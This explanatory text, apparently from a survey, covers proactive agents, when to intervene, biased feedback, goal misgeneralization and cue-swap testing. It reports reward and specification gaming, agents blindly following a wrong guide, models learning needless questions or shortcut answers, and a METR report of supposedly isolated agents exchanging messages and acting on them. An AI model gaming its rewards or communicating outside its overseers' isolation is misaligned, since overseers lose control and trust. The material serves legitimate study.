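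Rating an agent moment by moment can also make it short-sighted. To reach a pan at the back of a cupboard, the agent may have to take everything else out first, which a rater could judge as making a mess. The researchers warn that an agent may avoid such a step even when it is the only way to do what the person asked.

In these experiments, the person had already asked for something, so raters could judge progress towards it. An agent that can act without being asked must first decide whether to act.

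### When help is worth the interruption

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey, describe this decision as a choice between staying silent, asking a question, offering help that the person can refuse, and acting directly. The advantage of intervening is

$$\Delta=\max_{a\ne\text{silent}}Q(b,a)-Q(b,\text{silent})$$

Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the situation and $Q(b,a)$ is the expected return from action $a$, including its later effects and the downsides of interrupting. The agent should intervene only if $\Delta$ is positive.

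Suppose a workshop robot sees someone looking around and estimates the probability $p$ that they want a screwdriver from the next room. The table gives the value of each choice.

| Robot's choice | Person wants the screwdriver | Person does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 5 | −1 |
| Fetch it | 8 | −4 |

Asking has an expected value of $6p-1$, and fetching the screwdriver has an expected value of $12p-4$. The robot should stay silent if $p$ is below 17 per cent, ask if it is between 17 and 50 per cent, and fetch the screwdriver if it is above 50 per cent.

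These thresholds assume that the robot must decide now. If $p$ is 40 per cent, asking is worth 1.4 and fetching is worth 0.8. But suppose the robot could learn what the person wants by watching for a few more seconds, and the delay would reduce the screwdriver's value from 8 to 7. Waiting is then worth $0.4\times7=2.8$, twice as much as asking. Tang and colleagues therefore include the chance to help later in the value of silence. A trigger based only on the probability of need leaves out that chance.

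The answer to a question is useful to an agent only if it could change what the agent does. But judges may reward questions that seem considerate, and a model can then learn to ask needless ones.

Tang and colleagues treat permission separately from costs and benefits. An assistant without permission to send an email should not send it, however useful the email would be, but it may ask for permission. It also should not treat a person's acceptance of earlier suggestions as permission.

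### How biased feedback moves the threshold

A real robot does not start with a table of values and may have to estimate them from people's reactions. For simplicity, suppose the workshop robot can only fetch the screwdriver or stay silent. If wanted help is worth $B$ and unwanted help costs $C$, the robot should act when

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

With the values above, the threshold is $4/12$, or 33 per cent. If people politely hide half their annoyance, the robot estimates the cost as 2 instead of 4, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The robot then fetches the screwdriver when $p$ is 25 per cent. It estimates an average gain of 0.5, but the person actually loses 1 on average.

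The opposite happens if people complain about unwanted help but take useful help for granted. If their reactions show only half the benefit, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The robot then does nothing when $p$ is 40 per cent, although helping would be worth 0.8 on average.

The agent also gets no feedback when it stays silent, so it does not find out whether the person wanted help. Suppose people want help at 20 out of 100 moments, and the agent offers it only at the 10 most obvious ones. If people accept nine of these offers, the acceptance rate is 90 per cent, but the agent has missed 11 moments when people wanted help. Rewarding it for a high acceptance rate would encourage it to be even more selective.

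Tang and colleagues suggest choosing at random whether to intervene at some moments, where it is safe and ethical, and recording the probability of each choice. Researchers can then use the records to estimate how well a different policy would do. If the old policy offered help with probability 0.1 and a new one would do so with probability 0.5, each recorded offer counts five times. This cannot work in situations where the old policy never offered help. The simple weighting also assumes that one intervention does not affect the next, which is often false when someone uses an assistant all day.

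Too much help can do harm beyond each interruption. *When Not to Help* (2025) argues that withholding unnecessary advice can keep people engaged for longer, and that silence at the right time can be as valuable as guidance. Tang and colleagues describe comparing three policies using a simplified simulated user, so the result depends on how that user model represents the effects of too much advice.

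Advice can also make a person's judgement worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's advice as independent evidence even when it partly repeats what they already know. Suppose a mechanic has heard a noise that makes a worn bearing three times as likely as a loose belt. An assistant that has heard only that noise gives the same odds. If the mechanic counts the noise twice, the odds become nine to one, and their confidence rises from 75 to 90 per cent without any new evidence. In this model, weak advice does more harm than good when the overlap is intermediate, so withholding it is better. A sufficiently capable system can still help, because its new information outweighs the double-counting.

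### A hand-written trigger

Designers can also specify by hand how an agent decides whether to intervene. *ProAct* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid robot that talks with people. One part of the system produces speech and gestures in real time. In parallel, a language model reviews the conversation and camera images about every four seconds to decide whether the robot should take the initiative.

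The language model gives a score from 1 to 5 to each of five possible reasons to act:

- Something has changed in the surroundings.
- The person seems to need help.
- The conversation has reached a suitable point.
- Social convention calls for a response.
- The person needs emotional support.

The model can plan a gesture or movement if any score is at least 4, but it can change what the robot says only if a score reaches 5. The researchers chose the threshold of 4 by experiment, because lower values caused too many interruptions and higher values made the robot miss opportunities to help.

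This rule is easy to inspect and adjust, but it uses only the highest score. One 4 triggers an action even if all the other scores are 1, while five scores of 3 do not. The robot also does not separately estimate the harm of interrupting, so a single threshold has to account for both that harm and the need for help.

Zhang and colleagues tested the robot's decisions on 40 recorded scenes. In 30 of them the robot should have acted, for example by warning someone about a hot kettle. In the other ten it should have held back, for example when a person stood up to get water, which could be mistaken for leaving. The table gives precision, the share of the robot's interventions that were appropriate, and recall, the share of scenes needing an intervention in which it acted. They played each scene three times. They do not report the number of false alarms directly, but it can be calculated from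 precision and recall if every replay counts separately.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms in 30 trap replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAct | 0.878 | 0.800 | 10 |
| ProAct without the scores | 0.730 | 0.722 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 deciding directly | 0.600 | 0.500 | 30 |

The scores clearly helped, but the robot still acted in about a third of the trap replays. Three quarters of the scenes called for action, so a robot that always acted would have had a precision of 0.75 and perfect recall. Most moments in everyday life call for no intervention, so even a low rate of false alarms could be irritating. ProAct used GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison with GPT-5.1 changed both the language model and the method. Newer models might do better without explicit scores.

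People found the robot more comfortable to interact with when it could take the initiative than when it only responded, and they were more willing to use it again. This comparison does not show whether the hand-written threshold was the best one. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning the trigger from interactions and using human feedback to adapt it to each person.

### Learning from simulated users

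Collecting enough human reactions to train an agent is expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate users. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments in which an agent learns by conversing with these simulated users. They respond at every turn, and the designer chooses how to convert their feedback into reward, for example by scoring the whole conversation or by rewarding each turn separately.

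Scoring whole conversations worked better than making fine distinctions between turns, possibly because a question can seem unhelpful when the agent asks it but prove useful several turns later. The agents also needed supervised training on examples before reinforcement learning, to start interacting competently and to keep improving. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) also studies how to design rewards for social intelligence.

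The agents trained in *UserRL* worked well with different simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real people. But an agent can learn from a simulated user how disruptive its questions are only if the user's reactions reflect that disruption. If the simulated user answers every question without objecting, training does little to teach the agent when to stop asking.

Abramson and colleagues trained their reward model on people's judgements, then replayed recordings of people while the agent learned. In *UserRL*, language models simulate users who respond to what the agent says. This gives the agent practice at conversation but replaces people's judgements with a model's imitation of them.

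### What people like in a partner

Even real people's judgements of an agent may reflect more than how much it helped them. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, with 501 people and four agents playing the Coin Game described earlier, in which taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose points.

The agents differed in their target social value orientation and in how often they acted at random. Some had a target angle of 0° and were selfish, while others had a target of 45° and learned to leave their partner's coins alone. Half the agents always followed their learned policy, and the other half had each action replaced by a random one with probability 0.5. Participants saw the 45° agents as warmer and the agents without random actions as more competent.

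In two of the studies, participants played 12 one-minute games with all four agents and said which they preferred. They were paid according to their points. In the third, each participant played one game with one agent, then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Studies 2 and 3 added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 for a quality means participants favoured agents they rated higher on it. The last two columns show how well impressions and points predicted participants' preferences or choices, with higher values meaning a better fit.

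| Study | Warmth, odds ratio | Competence, odds ratio | Fit using impressions | Fit using points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Stated preference | 2.23 | 0.78 | 0.436 | 0.363 |
| 2: Stated preference | 2.63 | 0.81 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
| 3: Choice of partner | 2.10 | Not significant | 0.243 | 0.101 |

Participants' impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than their points did, and they strongly favoured agents that seemed warm. In the first two studies, they tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one, perhaps because an efficient selfish partner takes more of their coins. But impressions still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for points, so points alone do not explain the results.

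Some participants felt guilty about exploiting a generous agent, and one tried to take fewer points from it. Others were angry at the selfish agents. An agent trained on people's ratings might therefore learn to seem warm as well as to be useful. McKee and colleagues suggest that people's preferences could serve as a training objective, but warn that preferences may become a less informative measure once agents are trained on them. Giving people the option of playing alone is a useful check on their stated preferences, although it does not show whether the partner they choose serves them well over time.

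### Testing robots that take initiative

One way to test a proactive robot is to check whether it can recognize appropriate behaviour. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 22,000 human annotations of what a robot should do in 2,035 scenes, most of them generated images. The scenes involve matters such as privacy, politeness and personal space. For example, a robot that fetches water in someone else's glass completes its task but ignores who owns the glass.

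At least three people judged whether each proposed behaviour was proper, improper or invalid, and the majority decided the label. The benchmark also scores each answer by the share of annotators who agree with it, so a model that calls a behaviour proper when two out of three annotators did receives two thirds of a point. Fang and colleagues found that current models were not yet reliable, though giving them more social knowledge helped. The test uses single images, so it cannot show whether a robot would act at the right time or how people would respond.

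Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that a robot's effect on what people do next must be part of the test. They define the value of its presence as

$$\Delta V-\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals achieved, and $\Delta C$ is the change in the total cost of the person's and robot's actions. Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the robot. A robot can save effort or achieve a goal that would otherwise have gone unmet, but a mistake may create more work.

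Earlier evaluations compared a robot's actions with recordings of people living without it. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the person in the recording carries on as if nothing had happened. Patel and Chernova instead simulated users who follow recorded routines in three households but respond when the robot moves something. In one version, a language model determines whether the user accepts the change, undoes it or moves the object somewhere else.

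The table compares how well several methods work with these adaptive users. F1 combines precision and recall in a score from 0 to 1. Net actions saved is the number of actions the robot saves the user, minus the extra ones needed to undo its mistakes, as a percentage of the user's normal actions.

| Method | F1 with recordings | F1 with adaptive users | Net actions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% |
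| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% |
| Language model alone | Not reported | 0.076 | −174.5% |
| GAP | Not reported | 0.388 | 17.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of future moves | Not reported | 0.617 | 44.4% |

STREAK scored higher than the other method tested with recordings, but it made the adaptive users take about 2.6 times as many actions as normal to complete a routine. The robot's mistakes also changed its later training data, which could lead to more mistakes.

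Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, learns a household's goals and routines and predicts what the user will want next. It then learns how early to act and which placements the user tends to accept. If the user rejects a placement, GAP avoids repeating it for a while. Unlike ProAct, which uses a fixed trigger, GAP adapts these choices to the user's responses, although its designers still set the minimum confidence it needs to consider an action.

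Rejected actions were also useful for training. When the researchers removed them from the training data, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points in tests with a simpler, scripted user. A designer who keeps only examples of successful help may therefore discard information the robot needs to avoid further mistakes.

These results come from simulated users. The simulation assumes that every action takes the same effort, except for the extra effort of dealing with a misplaced object. It does not measure annoyance or loss of privacy. It also keeps the user's goals almost unchanged, so it cannot show whether a robot would free people to do other things they value.

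Evidence from people is still limited. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compared, only two measured outcomes for people. One involved 12 participants for about an hour. The other followed 1,508 students' use of an assistant over a semester, but its records were anonymous, so the researchers could not tell whether individual students benefited.

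## Why learned agents rely on the wrong social cues

An agent can learn to respond to the wrong features of its partners even when task rewards, sanctions and people's judgements are all accurate. Suppose that in training, every partner that knows the way out of a building wears blue and walks steadily, while every partner that is lost wears red and hesitates. An agent that follows blue partners earns the same reward as one that follows steady walkers. The two agents behave differently only when colour and gait conflict, as when a steady walker wears red.

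A very small policy shows what training does with such a tie. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a steady walker and −1 for a hesitant one, and let $x_2$ be 1 for blue and −1 for red. The agent follows a partner with probability

$$P(\text{follow})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

The policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to its input. Since $x_1=x_2$ for every partner in training, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random initial value. Suppose the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3, and training adds 2 to each. The agent now follows steady partners in blue 99 per cent of the time. For a steady partner in red, the sum is $2.1-2.3=-0.2$, so the agent follows 45 per cent of the time, the same as before training.

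How a cue is encoded also affects how much the agent relies on it. If blue and red enter the network as 2 and −2, the weight on colour grows twice as fast as the weight on walking. Starting from zero, training might produce a weight of 1 on walking and 2 on colour. The agent would then follow a steady partner in blue 99 per cent of the time and a steady partner in red 5 per cent of the time. Reward did not favour colour in either this case or the previous one, where the result was due to chance. Here it is due to a bias in the network's input.

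### Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from other failures

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that an agent's behaviour appears to maximize its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the two differ in a new environment, where the agent still acts capably but earns little reward under the intended objective. Formally, they count an agent's path $\tau$ as goal-directed if it is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking policies than under a mixture of arbitrary policies, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$.

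Two conditions seem necessary for an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently in a new environment. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, and a goal other than the intended one must coincide with reward in training but not afterwards. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal.

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it pursue that goal. It does not assume that the network represents a goal internally or wants anything.

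A badly written reward causes a different problem. Selfish agents that strip the orchard in Harvest are doing what they are rewarded for. In an example from *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 80 per cent of the evaluators mistakenly penalized a simulated hopping robot for speed, and a standard agent learned from this feedback to stand still. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent exploits a reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted.

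Plain incompetence is a separate kind of failure. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

To tell a wrong reward from a wrong generalization, a designer can ask how the training feedback would have scored the unwanted behaviour if it had come up, but this can be hard to establish. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If the raters would have preferred a refusal, the model had misgeneralized. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, predicts that such cases will become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated.

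### Following a guide that is always wrong

The clearest social example is MEDAL-ADR, the agent from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* that learned to follow an expert bot from sphere to sphere. Its reward correctly depended on visiting the spheres in the right order, not on following the bot. But the bot always knew that order, so in training, following it also meant getting the order right.

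Shah and colleagues separated the two by changing the bot that guided the agent. They placed the trained agent in new worlds, 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. The bot now stayed for the whole episode instead of disappearing at random. It was the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They tested the agent with each type of bot on 100 random seeds.

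In the randomly chosen videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent does about as well as the expert when the two are together. When it is with the anti-expert, it follows that bot from one wrong sphere to the next, losing points as it goes. Because it is good at navigating and following, it scores far below the 0 or 1 point that an agent usually earns by doing nothing or moving at random.

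MEDAL-ADR's observations included its past reward, so it also had evidence that something was wrong, but it kept following the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues write that a better agent would follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, register the penalty at the second, and then explore other orders.

The agent's training may explain this. It trained beside a bot that was always right, so a penalty meant that the agent had strayed from the bot's route and could correct the mistake by following more closely.

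The agent could have avoided the losses without knowing the order, by staying out of the spheres. Otherwise, this might be partly a failure of competence, since the agent may have been unable to work out the order alone in such large worlds.

The researchers deliberately constructed several of their other examples to produce misgeneralization. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, this one needed no coaxing.

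### When checking a guide pays

In the example with blue and red partners, reward is indifferent between the two cues. With a guide that is always right, reward can actively favour the worse habit, because checking takes effort. Suppose that an episode earns 10 points if the agent follows a right guide and −10 if it follows a wrong one. An agent that checks the guide stops in time to limit the loss to 0, but checking costs 0.2 points in every episode. If a share $q$ of guides are wrong, the average returns are

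$$V_{\text{follow}}=10(1-q)-10q=10-20q$$

$$V_{\text{check}}=10(1-q)-0.2=9.8-10q$$

Checking is better when $10q>0.2$, which means that more than 2 per cent of guides must be wrong.

| Share of wrong guides | Follow without checking | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| 2% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 100% | −10.0 | −0.2 |

If all the training guides are right, an agent that begins with a tendency to check will gradually lose it, because checking lowers its score by 0.2 points per episode and never brings any benefit. If the trained agent then meets an anti-expert, it loses 10 points per episode, while an agent that checks would lose 0.2.

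A few wrong guides may not be enough either. When 3 per cent of guides are wrong, checking earns 9.5 points on average and blind following earns 9.4. The returns from blind following vary so much that an agent would need more than 1,000 episodes just to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.1. The agent must also learn how to check before it can earn as much from checking as the table shows. If it responds poorly to its first few penalties, it will earn less.

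The right response to other agents can also change during an episode, sometimes because of what the agent has done. In another game by Shah and colleagues, five monsters chase an agent that earns points for apples. The agent can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so picking up shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

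### Which cue the network favours

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In their version of CoinRun, a video game, the only reward came from a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

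The substitute does not have to match the goal perfectly. In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents trained with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner still relied on location, even though it no longer identified the reward exactly, until the region was quite large.

An agent can learn to treat a means as a goal, as another of their games shows. The agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward. Following was likewise only a means to reward for MEDAL-ADR, but the agent kept following when doing so no longer led to reward.

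When two visual cues conflict, it is hard to predict which one an agent will use. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes, then tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. By contrast, shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, and a cross was the most influential shape.

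Brown and Young also found that earlier training affects which cues an agent learns later. Most of their agents trained on one object and then on another. Features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that learned to approach red crosses and then red rings would value the ring shape less than if the crosses had been black.

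A similar effect could occur in social learning, although the objects in these mazes were not partners. An agent might first learn from experts whose blue colour shows their success, like those in Goal Cycle. If it later trained with partners whose colour and track record both showed their competence, it could be slower to learn to use the track record because it already relied on colour.

### The effect of the random seed

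In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined how much the preference for the yellow gem depended on chance. They simplified the maze so that training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In their first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined each network's initial weights and training mazes.

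Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Most agents remained competent, reaching one object or the other quickly.

The explanation is probably that the network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green also goes to a green line, so an observer might conclude that it has learned to recognize lines, while one that relies on red goes to the yellow gem instead. When the researchers made the background black and had agents choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each.

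The choice of channel only partly explained the agents' preferences. Their preferences between the red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about both colour and shape.

Some preferences were very rare. The researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a handful of agents would probably never see such a case, and a developer who trained only that one could not tell that it was unusual.

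This matters for social agents because developers often judge a training method by one or a few trained networks. Robots that differed only in their random seeds could follow their training partners equally well and still differ in which stranger they trust. Agents also depend on the habits of their particular training partners, as described earlier, which is a second source of accidental differences.

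### Needless questions

An agent can pick up the wrong pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$ with a user's help. Each example contained exactly two unknown variables, so the computer always asked two questions before answering. They also explained in the prompt that the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and gives the answer once it knows them all.

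The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each. It generalized correctly to one and three unknowns. But according to *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), the model always asked at least one question, even when there were no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had supplied the 6.

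All ten examples fit two rules, asking about each unknown and asking at least once before answering. Only the written instruction distinguished the two, and the examples had more influence than the instruction. Nobody had rewarded Gopher for asking, and its weights did not change during the test, so the habit of asking first came from the prompt. An assistant that learns from human feedback could develop the same habit in its weights if all its training requests were vague, because asking first would always have earned approval.

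### Language-model agents and unreliable peers

Newer models than Gopher also make mistakes about whom to believe. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to answer maths and coding questions after seeing answers from two peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model could also see how both had answered five earlier questions, so it had the information to tell which to trust. Training rewarded only the model's final answer.

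A model could succeed by using the peers' records, or by ignoring those records and picking whichever current answer looked better. To find out which it had learned, the researchers reversed the peers' reliability in one test, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. In a second test, both peers were wrong. The table compares the models' accuracy when the peers showed their reasoning with that of versions of the same models trained without peers.

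| Model and task | Trained without peers | One peer right, as in training | Reliability reversed | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, maths | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2, maths | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, coding | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2, coding | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Reversing the peers' reliability made little difference, so the models had learned almost nothing from the records. This helped them in this test because the records pointed to the wrong peer, but it would hurt them if a wrong answer came with convincing reasoning and a bad record was the only warning. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 74 questions, so a gap of two or three points is only a couple of answers.

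The models did much worse when both peers were wrong, and accuracy fell to between 5 and 14 per cent if the peers gave answers without reasoning. Qwen 2.5 answered 64.9 per cent of the maths questions correctly when trained without peers, but only 5.4 per cent with two wrong peers that gave no reasoning. Many of these questions were therefore not too hard for the model. In training, one peer had always been right, so choosing between the peers' answers had worked as well as solving the problem and took less effort. Something similar happened to MEDAL-ADR, though nobody has shown that the language models were pursuing agreement as a goal.

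These models were small, and the results do not show how often the strongest models make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues report that frontier models were nearly perfectly accurate when a method made them explicitly assess their peers' records, which implies that they made some errors without it. In the NormGym tests described earlier, even leading models of 2026 inferred rules that their community did not have. Agents may also receive messages that their developers did not plan for. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and acted on them.

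*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) give different weight to such failures. The first, a survey of language-model agents, warns that a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone detects it. The second accepts that some misgeneralization will go undetected, but argues that no known example comes close to the kind that would lead to catastrophe, and that many examples involve very simple systems. It adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

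Being able to explain the right behaviour makes some crude errors less likely, but an agent with that ability may still act differently. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge moves, for example, but it hardly used that skill in the full NormGym test. No one yet knows how common goal misgeneralization is in practice, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed examples provide little evidence about it.

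## Testing and steering which cues an agent uses

If every partner that knows the way is blue, an agent's score cannot show whether it follows partners for their colour or for their success. To find out, a tester can change one cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent acts differently. Researchers did this in the anti-expert and two-option tests described earlier, where they changed only what the guide did. Zhou and colleagues also changed one cue when they reversed the reliability of two peers advising a language model.

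### Colour against success

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that can test which cues an agent uses. Six players repeatedly pair up to row across a river and collect apples. If both partners paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. If either flails instead, the boat has a 10 per cent chance of moving, and a partner who is paddling loses 0.5 points. Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it for one episode. If most purple players paddle, an agent can reasonably start by judging partners by colour, but an agent that remembers badges can learn which individual players paddle.

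The researchers used a simplified model to calculate what an agent gains by looking beyond colour. In the model, a race is worth 3 points with a cooperative partner and nothing with an uncooperative one. If half the players of the agent's preferred colour cooperate, an agent that chooses only by colour earns an average of 12 points over eight races. It earns 21 if it also leaves uncooperative partners, and 22.5 if it watches how everyone behaves. But if 95 per cent of the preferred colour cooperate, choosing by colour alone earns 22.8 points, and watching behaviour adds only about 1.

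This small gain may help explain why every type of agent that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained in the game relied heavily on colour. Agents relied on it less if they had a recurrent network or if their training population was less biased.

A cue-swap test for one of these agents could work as follows:

1. Script two partners, one that always paddles and one that always flails.
2. Have the agent row one race with each, so that it has evidence about both.
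3. Let the agent choose between them for the next race.
4. Repeat the episode with the colours as in training, with the colours swapped, and with both partners the same colour. Set the colours at the start, because a partner that changed colour halfway through would be a new cue in itself.
5. Repeat everything with different badges and starting positions, and with agents trained from many random seeds.

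The table shows how often three idealized agents would choose the partner that paddles.

| What the agent relies on | Colours as in training | Colours swapped | Both the same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Success only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, but mainly colour | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The version with matching colours distinguishes an agent that ignores success from one that uses it only to break ties, but swapping the colours does not. The designer can therefore use the matching version to find out whether the agent has already learned to judge its partners. The tester should also check that the agent still boards a boat and rows competently after the swap. If it doesn't, it may be choosing at random because the scene is unfamiliar.

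### Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners

Testing an agent with unfamiliar players can reveal a problem even if the tester does not suspect a particular cue, as a cue-swap test requires. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The agents then play the same game, without further learning, alongside bots they did not encounter in training.

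In some tests, the bots outnumber the agents, and the agents may have to fit in with an existing convention. In others, the agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, which shows whether that agent depends on others to do part of the work. The researchers checked beforehand that the bots behaved as intended. The later version by Agapiou and colleagues has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

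The main score is the tested agents' average return, rescaled so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Testing revealed failures that did not show up in training. In two games, some agents trained to maximize the group's reward did as well among themselves as selfish agents did, but with strangers they scored closer to an agent that acted at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them.

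An agent can score well without using the right cue, or any cue at all. In one of Agapiou and colleagues' cooking scenarios, an agent that ignored its observations and acted at random performed best. It kept out of the way of the competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Comparing scenarios can show whether an agent adapts its behaviour. In a version of the berry-planting game described earlier, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that mostly plant red. In another scenario, the bots mostly plant green. An agent that always planted red would do well in the first scenario without looking at anyone. An agent that plants red in the first and green in the second has adapted to something, which could be the bots' planting, the colour of the field or the colour of the bots themselves, since players take on the colour of what they plant. A tester could narrow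 this down by showing all the players in grey.

### Estimating which partners matter

Researchers can also train a second model to predict an agent's behaviour, then examine what the predictions depend on. Tacchetti, Song et al. (2018), in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, did this with a network that represents a game as a graph. Each agent and object is a point, and lines connect every agent to the other agents and to every object. For each line, the network calculates a list of numbers, called a message, that represents how the agent or object at one end affects the agent at the other. The network learned to predict agents' next actions from 500,000 recorded episodes.

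The researchers tested the model on a version of the Stag Hunt in which an agent can collect an apple alone for 5 points but needs a second agent to capture a stag, which is worth 10. Each message is a list of numbers, and its size (its length as a vector) helped to predict which object an agent would move towards or away from. The messages between two agents were larger just before they captured a stag than just afterwards, but eating an apple made no such difference. Messages were also larger when apples were scarce and the agents had to compete for them.

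To find out whether a partner helps or hinders an agent, Tacchetti and colleagues trained the model to predict the agent's return and compared

$$\Delta=\hat R_{\text{with partner}}-\hat R_{\text{without partner}}$$

The second prediction leaves out the line between the two agents, so the model lacks information about exactly what the partner is doing. If the model predicts 18 points with this information and 14 without it, the partner's current situation is helping the agent by about 4 points. Half the training examples lacked the line, so that the model would learn to make predictions without it. The comparison showed that partners helped each other most around the capture of a stag.

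This method needs only recordings of behaviour, so researchers could also apply it to people, but the designer must list the objects and their properties. The model received each agent's position and last action but not its colour, so it could not have detected that an agent was relying on colour. Even with colour included, if blue partners always succeeded in the recordings, the model could predict equally well from colour or success. Identifying which cue the agent used would require recordings in which the two conflict.

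### Comparing policies that see different features

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, create such conflicts and check whether an agent would do better if it ignored some of its inputs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the states where the agent expects a higher return than in any state it could reach next. These often come just before a large reward.
2. Train a second network that sees a randomly chosen set of features in each episode, so that it learns a separate policy for each set.
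3. In each important state, change one feature to a value that creates a situation the agent has rarely met.
4. Run the agent's policy and the restricted policies for a few steps. If a restricted policy does much better, the agent probably relied on a misleading feature.

The comparison matters because changing a feature can make a task impossible. In that case, all the policies fail, and the method does not attribute the failure to the agent's choice of cue.

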